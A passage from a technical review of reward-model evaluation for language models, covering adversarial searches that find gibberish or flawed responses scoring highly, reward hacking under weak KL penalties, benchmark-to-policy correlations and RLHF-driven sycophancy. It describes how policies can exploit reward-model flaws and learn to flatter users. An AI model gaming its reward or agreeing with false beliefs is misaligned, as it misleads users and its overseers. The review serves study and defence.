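The choice of judge can change the result substantially. NVIDIA's 70B model looks fairly robust when Llama 405B judges the responses but very weak when people do. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language model judges may overrate the same responses that the reward model does. The human results come from only about 50 pairs each, but a sample of that size can't explain the difference between 83% and 24%.

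Each model had its own weakness, which people could easily spot. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. NVIDIA's 70B model did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and its 340B model rewarded missing punctuation. Responses that got undeserved high scores from one model rarely got them from another.

The team then used such failures to train an 8B reward model. They added about 1,000 pairs in which the response found by the search was the rejected one, retrained the model, and repeated the process once. In RLHF with the retrained model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. The process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. In the experiment with a gold model, the best policy improved only slightly, so the main benefit was more room for error in deciding when to stop. The RewardBench score rose from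 83.3 to 84.0, so a user would hardly notice the difference from that score. After two rounds, the search no longer found failures, but another kind of search still might.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) searched for high-scoring text that no reader would accept as an answer. Two versions of the search each produced eight texts for each of 100 prompts. The percentages show how often this meaningless text scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

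| Text | Mean score, Skywork V2 Llama 8B | Mean score, Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| First search | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| Second search | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

The Llama-based reward model ranked first in the RewardBench 2 paper's evaluation. On one prompt, for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a string of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages scored 43.8, while GPT-5's story scored 30.6. Random text scored badly, so the search had to find particular patterns rather than just any unfamiliar text.

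The same two Skywork models supplied the gold score in Wang's experiment, and *APLOT* used the Skywork 27B model that Adv-RM fooled every time. If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, it could distort the curves in both experiments, which is a good reason to add human judges or checkable answers. The choice of gold model doesn't invalidate the curves, though, because no policy in either experiment trained against it.

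### Does meaningless text matter under a KL penalty?

Zhang and colleagues switched the KL penalty off. With a strong penalty, a policy would have little reason to write such text. Suppose its normal answers score about as well as GPT-5's, so meaningless text gains 26 points, and let $p$ be the probability that the starting policy writes it. By the RLHF formula, the text makes up most of the optimal policy's output only if

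$$\log(1/p) < 26/\beta$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 260 nats. For a text of 2,048 tokens, $\log(1/p)$ easily exceeds that. It is about 9,400 if the starting policy gives each token a 1% chance on average, and still about 3,300 for a repetitive text with a 20% chance per token.

A policy learns only from responses it produces, so this text would also have to appear during training. Text this unlikely would never appear by chance. Because random text scores far below normal answers, small steps away from ordinary prose would probably lower the reward at first. The risk is negligible for best-of-N sampling from an ordinary policy.

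However, many training runs use a weak penalty or none. Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.005$, which raises the limit to 5,200 nats, enough to make the repetitive text optimal in principle. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty. The penalty also has no effect on text from outside the training run, such as web pages that a team filters with a reward model or submissions from strangers that it ranks.

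The penalty also does little to prevent bad behaviour that the starting policy already shows occasionally. If 1% of its responses have a flaw that the reward model overrates, a policy that always shows the flaw can be only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from the starting policy. Best-of-16 has a 15% chance of drawing at least one such response, and best-of-256 has a 92% chance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that distance from the starting policy can't be used to rank methods by vulnerability, because the reward model's worst errors may be close to where training starts.

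The 97.6% and 100% figures show that a very high score is no evidence of quality, which matters directly to anyone who scores text from untrusted sources. They don't predict what will happen when a team runs RLHF with a substantial penalty. Ordinary training is more likely to produce the readable failures that Adv-RM found, since a policy can start leaving out punctuation or repeating the prompt without moving far from normal language.

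### What a robustness statement has to specify

Two robustness results are comparable only if the developers used the same policy, search budget and judge, and reported KL in the same way. With the same reward models, Wang's Llama policies had much more unconfirmed gain than the Qwen policies. Changing the judge moved one Adv-RM result from 24% to 83%. Wahi recommends that studies describe what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as the truth. For a reward model, the description should include any base model or preference data that the judge shares with the reward model.

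This is how a statement might look for an invented reward model:

| | Best-of-N | RLHF | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3 8B, 1,000 user prompts | The same | Search starts from Qwen3 8B |
| Search budget | N up to 256 | 600 steps of 512 responses, $\beta = 0.01$, three runs | 300,000 scored responses, no KL penalty |
| KL per response | 3.2 nats at the peak, at most 4.5 at the end | 60 nats at the peak, 140 at the end | 900 nats at the end |
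| Judge | Three people per pair, 300 prompts | The same | The same |
| Result | Beats the starting policy 68% of the time at the peak, 66% at the end | 71% at the peak, 63% at the end | 74% of the high-scoring responses are worse than the starting policy's |

A release should report the effect of rewording in a separate entry, giving accuracy before and after each change. An average over 28 changes would combine the effects of harmless changes, such as added spaces, with those of misleading comments.

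The search budget is especially important when a developer reports finding no failures. Finding none among 1,000 scored responses is much weaker evidence than finding none among 300,000, and in either case a different search method might still find failures. Developers should also publish a sample of the highest-scoring responses from the best-of-N and RLHF tests, so that readers can quickly spot problems they could not infer from a win rate, such as missing punctuation or evasive answers.

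## Which measurements predict how good the resulting language model is?

A benchmark score is useful if reward models with higher scores also lead to better language models. To test this, researchers measure several reward models, use each one to train the same policy or to choose among its responses, and compare the results with the measurements. They usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the results and measurements follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only how the two rank the reward models. Most of these studies are small because each reward model adds one data point and, for RLHF, requires a policy training run.

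### Choosing among finished responses

Malik and colleagues ran the largest study. They generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat, using Tülu 3 8B SFT, a language model that Ai2 had fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best response to each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average test results of the responses they picked.

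Among the domain scores, Factuality correlated most strongly with the overall result. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests directly requires those skills. Math predicted results especially well on the mathematics and coding tests, so a team that wants to select programs should look at the Math score before the average.

Other results are much weaker. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an analysis in which benchmarks of response pairs, such as the original RewardBench, had Spearman correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 with best-of-N results. RMB's correlations were higher, from 0 to 0.7.

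As with the agreement between benchmarks, the wide range of reward models in Malik's study probably explains part of the difference, and a team choosing among the leaders should expect a correlation below 0.87. If the candidates' scores spread only a fraction $u$ as widely, and the scatter around the line stays the same, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

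With $r = 0.87$ and $u = 0.25$, the correlation falls to 0.40.

Benchmarks for process reward models have a similar weakness. In the survey's experiment, Skywork-PRM-7B scored only moderately on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in reasoning steps, but ranked first in four of six downstream tasks.

### Training on labels from a reward model

Frick and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct nine times with DPO, using labels from a different reward model each time. Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly selected rank that was the same for every reward model. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies and some models without this training.

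The best policy had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap at which the best would win about 56% of comparisons with the worst. The untrained policy scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models led to policies that scored slightly lower, though the margins of error, about 10 points each way, overlap.

Among the measurements in PPE, accuracy on human votes best predicted the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on checkable answers was a weaker predictor, and mathematics was the most useful subject. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models had almost no relation to the Arena scores. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues replaced the average over categories, such as coding or hard prompts, with a number close to each reward model's score in its weakest category. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward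 model is weak, so a high average offers little protection.

The 0.77 partly reflects how similar the benchmark is to the outcome. Both consist of votes on Chatbot Arena, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of conversations as the benchmark. A company whose users resemble the site's visitors can rely on this result more than one that serves lawyers or schoolchildren. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for style, the measurements based on human votes predicted them slightly less well, and those based on checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

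RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The team had picked popular, high-performing reward models from RewardBench's leaderboard, so their RewardBench scores covered a narrow range. Policies trained with the two Skywork models, whose training data overlapped with RewardBench, scored 1176 and 1173. The negative correlation is good evidence against relying on small differences at the top of that leaderboard, but not evidence that reward models with low RewardBench scores produce better language models.

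### Better scores stop helping in reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also trained the Tülu policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version that Ai2 had trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy to about 60.3 if they suited it. Below that range, worse reward models produced worse policies.

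RewardBench 2 can therefore rule out bad reward models for RLHF but can't rank the decent ones. The decent ones may still differ in ways the experiment hides, because the team reported the best checkpoint from each run over several settings. A reward model that lets the policy deteriorate soon after its peak would look as good as one that doesn't.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, found the same levelling off when they trained each of ten policies with each of ten reward models. All twenty models came from Llama 2 7B and differed in how much training data they had received. The policies answered questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and GPT-4 rated the answers.

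Lu and colleagues then checked how accurate their best reward model was on the policies' own responses. People compared 1,000 pairs of responses from two of the policies, and the reward model's rankings differed from theirs on 35% to 40% of the pairs, although it did well on the standard preference test. When the team removed the prompts that caused disagreement and repeated the training, the policy improved. A reward model's accuracy on other models' responses can therefore keep rising while its accuracy on the responses of the policy being trained stays low.

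*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a similar result. It compares how well several versions of accuracy predict which reward model leads to the better policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than the other versions, and it correlated negatively with the gain in true reward.

### When the base models don't match

The largest failures in the PPO experiment came from reward models whose base model or training prompts didn't match the policy's. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tülu policy, even when they had top scores on RewardBench 2. Policies also did worse when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's data and the PPO prompts came from the Tülu collection. The base model mismatch had the stronger effect, which persisted when the team weakened the KL penalty. With best-of-N sampling, the same reward models performed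 about as well as their scores predicted.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu policy were both trained from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B. They differ only in their later training, so a team can spot the problem only if the model card names the exact version.

It is less clear how general the problem is. The experiment used one starting policy, and only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as that policy. In the DPO experiment, a reward model built on InternLM2 led to the third-best policy, 26 points above the untrained one. Skywork's 8B model, built on the policy's own starting model, led to a policy that scored 2 points below the untrained one. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama policies with reward models from each family, and also found no clear advantage for matching families.

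Malik and colleagues advise teams to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the published weights. This is sensible, but a team can do it only if the developer has released the preference data and training settings.

### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the role of reward variance:

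$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses that the policy writes to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning makes responses that score above the policy's average more likely, so if nearly everything the policy writes gets the same score, the training signal is close to zero.

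Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the starting policy, and $c$ depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. Accuracy does not appear in it, so even a perfectly accurate reward model is slow if its variance is low. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The proof also rules out the possibility that the training signal starts out weak and then grows quickly.

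Here is an invented example with three possible responses and two reward models, P and Q:

| Response | Policy's probability | True quality | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 49% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

P ranks all three pairs correctly, while Q ranks B and C in the wrong order. But P barely separates A from B, which make up 99% of what the policy writes. P's reward variance is 0.011, compared with 0.249 for Q.

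To see the effect on training, take the simplest case that Razin and colleagues analyse, in which every response has its own adjustable parameter, and leave out the KL penalty. If $g$ is true quality and a bar marks an average over the policy's responses, true quality initially rises at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(g(y) - \bar g\big)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

This comes to 0.006 for P and 0.061 for Q, so Q, the less accurate reward model, improves the policy about ten times as fast. In a long enough run, P would produce the better policy, because it leads the policy to C while Q leads it to B. P is also better for best-of-N sampling, where it always selects the best of the sampled responses.

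Which reward model trains a policy faster depends on the policy. For one that writes A 1% of the time, B 49% and C 50%, P has a variance of 0.20 and Q of 0.011, so P now trains it faster. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that different starting policies can need different reward models. A variance figure on a model card is therefore informative only if the developer names the policy used to measure it.

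The scores also have to be on a common scale for their variances to be comparable. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 but doesn't make the reward model any better at separating good responses from bad ones. P and Q both use a scale from 0 to 1. For real reward models, a tester can divide each model's scores by their standard deviation over one shared set of responses to many prompts, and then compute the variance within each prompt. The effect of variance also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, divides scores by their standard deviation within each group of responses to a prompt. In the first example, dividing by the exact standard deviation for each prompt would reduce Q's advantage from tenfold to about twofold.

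### How well variance predicts results

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with Pythia 2.8B as the policy and ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and put all the scores on the same scale.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
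|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward after one pass over the training prompts. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.283 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.507 when measured on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940.

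The negative figures for accuracy are largely due to the compressed model, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow. They note that higher accuracy doesn't always go with worse results. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the five ordinary reward models identically, so this experiment can't show which matters more. It does show that accuracy on other models' responses, which most benchmarks report, can rank reward models almost in reverse.

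High variance doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it gave rose the most in training, but the gain did not carry over to the true reward. It also had the lowest RewardBench score of the four, 65.4. The best reward model varied from policy to policy.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

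A generative reward model also writes down its reasons, which a developer can check. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. It used each one to train Qwen3 8B with PPO, rewarding the policy when the reward model preferred its response to a fixed reference answer. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of science, code, instruction following and chat, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

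Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to reward models reaching correct verdicts for unsound reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. A reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic response to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic one contains a bulleted list, so a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to write lists.

To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each pair and then judge whether the reward model had identified the same decisive difference. On pairs from HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The team then correlated the trained policies' average test results with both the share of correct verdicts and the share of verdicts that were correct and had sound reasons.

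The data covers seven reward models, including RRM-32B. Because RRM-32B's collapse prompted the new measurement, the right-hand columns give the correlations recalculated from the published scores of the other six.

| Source of the pairs | Verdicts, all seven | Verdicts with sound reasons, all seven | Verdicts, without RRM-32B | Verdicts with sound reasons, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
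| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Sound reasons still predict better in every row, but much of the striking gap between 0.366 and 0.947 comes from one reward model.

An intervention gives better evidence than the correlations. Lai and colleagues trained two versions of the same reward model, rewarding one for correct verdicts and the other only for correct verdicts with sound reasons. Policies trained with the second version averaged 2.1 points higher with 8B reward models and 2.3 points higher with 14B ones. The largest gains were on chat tests, and one policy got worse at following precise instructions. As a counterexample, training the 14B model on verdicts alone lowered its share of sound, correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the resulting policy scored slightly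 higher (59.4 against 59.1).

Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and did the checking, so a reward model that reasons like Gemini has an advantage. The team compared Gemini's checks with human checks on only 53 examples and found good agreement. A pair can also have more than one valid reason for the same verdict.

### What makes an accuracy test more predictive

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how the design of a test affects its value. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels each time. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the outcome was the gain in gold score from optimizing the other model, divided by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself.

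Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a Pearson correlation of 0.752 with this outcome for best-of-1,280 sampling and 0.640 for PPO without a KL penalty. In both cases, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The team then varied the test:

- **Prompts:** For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted results in mathematics fairly well (0.61). For PPO, it hardly did (0.15).
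- **Quality of the responses:** Best-of-N results were easiest to predict from comparisons between average and poor responses. For PPO, comparisons between excellent and average ones worked better, probably because training moves the policy towards excellent responses.
- **Number of responses:** Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO.
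- **Calibration:** Expected calibration error predicted almost nothing, with correlations of 0.173 and 0.063.

Wen and colleagues also found that testing on the policy's own responses brought no consistent benefit, which seems to contradict Razin and colleagues. The choice of reward models may explain the disagreement. Random label errors make a reward model worse on all kinds of text, so the damage shows up on any set of responses. Published reward models learn from different data and are weak on different kinds of text, and Razin's experiment is closer to this case.

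### How much the correlations can support

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a large claim from only six reward models. Their benchmark tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. With a small policy, Qwen2.5 0.5B, its scores had Spearman correlations of 0.257 with best-of-16 results and 0.371 with PPO results. The researchers call the benchmark a faithful predictor, and it did better than two rivals, but with six models even a correlation of 0.8 could be chance. They point out that they measured each model's accuracy on about 1,000 examples, which makes the accuracy figures precise but doesn't add reward models to the comparison.

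*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations (unrelated to PRMBench), reports that its scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2. It concludes that the specialised benchmark predicts better. The reported p-values correspond to nine reward models, far too few to distinguish these two figures. The best-of-N results also measure only similarity to a reference response.

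An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent reward models is

$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\Big)$$

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Use | Measurement | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DPO | Accuracy on human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
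| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Pythia 2.8B | RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO | Variance | 0.834 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Pythia 2.8B | RLOO | Variance and accuracy | 0.940 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Qwen3 8B | PPO | Verdicts, HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Qwen3 8B | PPO | Verdicts with sound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 0.947 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
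| *PRMB* | 9 | Four policies | Best-of-N | *PRMB* score | 0.700 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | PPO | *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.371 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The table leaves out the results from Wen and colleagues because their 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models. Their results also show how unstable such correlations are. For PPO without a KL penalty, they report a Spearman correlation of 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in a later comparison of penalties.

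The true intervals are wider than those in the table because the reward models are not independent. Six of the seven reward models in Lai's study are Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B or further-trained versions of them. Many of the 113 in Malik's study are Ai2's own training runs, which share base models and data. A relationship that holds within one family of models may not hold across families.

Choosing a measurement after seeing the results also inflates its correlation. Frick and colleagues compared seven measurements in each of seven prompt categories. With only nine reward models, about one of 49 measurements would show a correlation above 0.67 by chance, even if none were related to the language model's quality. Accuracy on human votes is a natural first choice, so this concern applies less to its correlation of 0.77 than to the rise to 0.80 for the weakest category. Nobody has yet repeated the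 weakest-category result or the one on sound reasons with a new set of reward models.

### Measurements for each use

The evidence that measurements of a reward model predict how good the resulting language model is is strongest for best-of-N sampling. The model card of any reward model that people will use this way should report accuracy by domain, preferably measured on groups of responses from a single policy. This accuracy separates good reward models from poor ones, but differences of a few points among the best models mean little.

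Agreement with human votes is the best-supported predictor when the reward model is used to label DPO data, although the evidence comes from one experiment on one policy. A developer should report agreement separately for each category, which takes no extra work.

For RLHF, benchmark accuracy works as a minimum requirement. Beyond that, the most useful figures are accuracy and reward variance on a named policy's own responses, with all scores on a common scale. A release should report both, because high variance speeds up training even when the scores are wrong. It should also state the exact base model and the source of the training prompts. For a generative reward model, the share of correct verdicts with sound reasons is a promising addition, as long as the developer names the model that judged the reasons.

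Neither a reward model's calibration error nor its ability to rank language models has been shown to predict policy quality. Teams that accept responses above a fixed score still need to know the calibration error.

None of these figures can replace a trial run with the policy a team intends to train. The team should test the policy repeatedly during the run, because that is how Lai and colleagues discovered the collapse.

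## Which measurements predict how safe the resulting language model is?

To find out which measurements predict safety, researchers would need to measure reward models in advance, as in the studies of quality, and then measure how often the trained policies help with harmful requests, flatter users, deceive them or treat groups of people unfairly. Very few studies have done this.

Malik and colleagues related five accuracy scores to the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO, but they reported no separate safety outcome. Frick and colleagues also measured helpfulness and correctness, as did Lai and colleagues. None of these studies tested whether scores in RewardBench 2's Safety domain predict how safe the resulting policy will be, though a team could easily assume they do.

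Success with human raters is a poor substitute for safety tests. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each trained a model to win human ratings, and their instructions didn't mention safety. StrongREJECT measures how useful a model's answers would be to someone with a harmful aim, so lower is safer. The models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4 on it, against 16.9 for the base model. They refused 54% to 64% of the harmful requests, while NVIDIA's Instruct model refused 99%. One safety score also can't replace the others. Nine of the ten models were more honest than NVIDIA's on another test, so at least two of the three models above were both more honest and more willing to help with harm than NVIDIA's.

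### When optimization increases flattery

The clearest link between a reward model and a safety outcome is a mathematical one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes a policy agree more often with a user's false belief. For one prompt that contains such a belief, let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. Under the RLHF formula, the probability of agreement changes by

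$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A=1) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}$$

(Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the $\beta$ used here.) The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward over the starting policy's responses. If optimization is weak, the change is approximately

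$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $p$ is how often the starting policy agrees and the bars mark average scores. Under weak optimization, agreement therefore increases if agreeing responses score higher on average. Under strong optimization, the few highest-scoring responses matter more than the averages.

Suppose a policy agrees with a certain false belief in 20% of its responses. Reward model F scores every agreeing response 1 and every correction 0.5. Reward model G scores every correction 1. It scores 90% of agreeing responses 0, but it scores the other 10%, which are especially warm, 2.

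| Reward model | Average score gap, agreeing minus correcting | Agreement at $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 0.3$ | At $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | +0.5 | 29% | 57% | 97% |
| G | −0.8 | 13% | 41% | 99.8% |

If a developer published only the average gap, G would appear to reduce flattery. It does so with a strong KL penalty, but with a weak one it is worse than F. The same reversal occurs with best-of-N sampling. With G, best-of-4 lowers agreement from 20% to about 8%, but best-of-16 raises it to 28% and best-of-64 to 73%.

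Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising, a fixed penalty subtracted from the score of every agreeing response. For G, the penalty is 0 at $\beta = 1$, 0.31 at $\beta = 0.3$ and 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer therefore can't build the smallest correction into a released reward model without knowing how each user will train. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which a policy could learn to evade. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

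Under weak optimization, amplification almost disappears if the starting policy hardly ever agrees with the false belief. But at $\beta = 0.1$, F raises the rate of agreement from 0.1% to 13%. That figure describes the end of perfect training, which real runs don't reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves, for a simplified policy, that scoring errors on sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect over a limited training time.

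### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user hints at an answer or challenges the model's reply, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Three public reward models scored the responses, and the agreeing ones had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

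The team then split the prompts by the direction of this gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. This comes close to the evidence described at the start of this section, because scores measured in advance on one language model's responses predicted how another's would change.

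But the experiment compares prompts, not reward models, so it doesn't show that a team could use the gap to choose between two releases. The three reward models, built on DeBERTa, OpenLLaMA 3B and a 7B Llama, had similar rates. The newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested differ much more in how often they favour responses that agree with a wrong suggestion. The agreeing and correcting responses also came from different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect higher scores for an encouraging tone. At least one prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and contains no false belief.

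Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing only the reward model. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B against both the original and a BIASREDUCER-edited version of a Mistral-based reward model. Training against the edited version made the policies less verbose and sycophantic while preserving the quality of their responses. Because the experiment covers a single reward model, it shows that removing a bias can help, but not how much improvement to expect from a given change in a bias score.

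### What the developer and the user each have to measure

The covariance depends on the starting policy, so the developer of a reward model can't calculate it for someone else's policy. The developer can instead measure how the reward model scores responses that agree with a false belief in the prompt and responses that correct it, using a few hundred prompts and responses from at least two language models. The developer should report the average gap between the two scores and the share of agreeing responses among the top-scoring 1% and 10%, since those top responses determine what happens under strong optimization. Releasing the prompts and code lets others repeat the measurement.

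A user then has to sample responses from their own policy, label which ones agree, and score them. For $n$ responses to one prompt, the predicted rate of agreement after training is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{r_i/\beta}}$$

This forecast needs no training run. But when $\beta$ is small, one or two top responses can dominate the sum, so the forecast is reliable only for weak optimization. For best-of-N, the user can run the selection and count the unsafe responses.

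The preference data can also give an early warning, because the score gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences, the average gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters choose agreement. The win rate can be misleading. For example, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time on 95% of such pairs, but only 0.01% of the time on the other 5%, agreement wins 57% of comparisons and still gets a slightly lower average score.

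Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person shares any misconceptions in the prompt. They have not tested this, but it would apply to Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. A release can easily state whether raters judged responses to their own prompts.

### A probe for harmlessness, fairness and ethics

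*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) comes closest to the ideal design. Its benchmark, MRMBench, uses the internal vector from which the reward model computes its score, rather than the score itself. It keeps the reward model fixed and trains a small classifier to predict a label such as "harmful" or "harmless" from that vector. The classifier's accuracy shows how much information about harm the vector contains. The benchmark's six original dimensions are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

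To relate these accuracies to training results, the team made ten reward models by training each of two Llama models on five amounts of preference data, ranging from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. They used each reward model to train the same Llama 3.1 8B policy with PPO, and measured how often the trained policy's responses beat the untrained policy's on each dimension.

| Dimension | Correlation with the policy's win rate | Approximate 95% interval for ten models |
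|---|---|---|
| Each of the six original dimensions | Above 0.8 | – |
| Fairness, added later | 0.88 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Ethics, added later | 0.83 | 0.42 to 0.96 |

These are the only correlations here between measurements on several reward models and safety outcomes in policies trained with them, and several features of the design weaken them. The reward models differ only in base model and amount of data, and more data probably improves every dimension. A fairness probe could therefore predict fair treatment by detecting which reward models were trained on more data. Huo and colleagues could check this by testing whether the fairness probe predicts fair treatment better than the verbosity probe does.

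The outcome measures are also narrow. The team measured harmlessness by win rate on XSTest, a set of prompts designed mainly to catch excessive refusal. GPT-4o supplied the fairness and ethics labels for the probes. The team compared the automatic judgements with human ones only for coherence, complexity and verbosity.

A probe can show that a reward model contains information about harmfulness, but not how that information affects its scores. A reward model that reliably distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones and gave the harmful ones high scores would pass the harmlessness probe. Probe results are therefore worth publishing only with data on the scores, such as the average score difference between harmful and harmless responses to the same prompt.

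### Does a fairer reward model produce a fairer policy?

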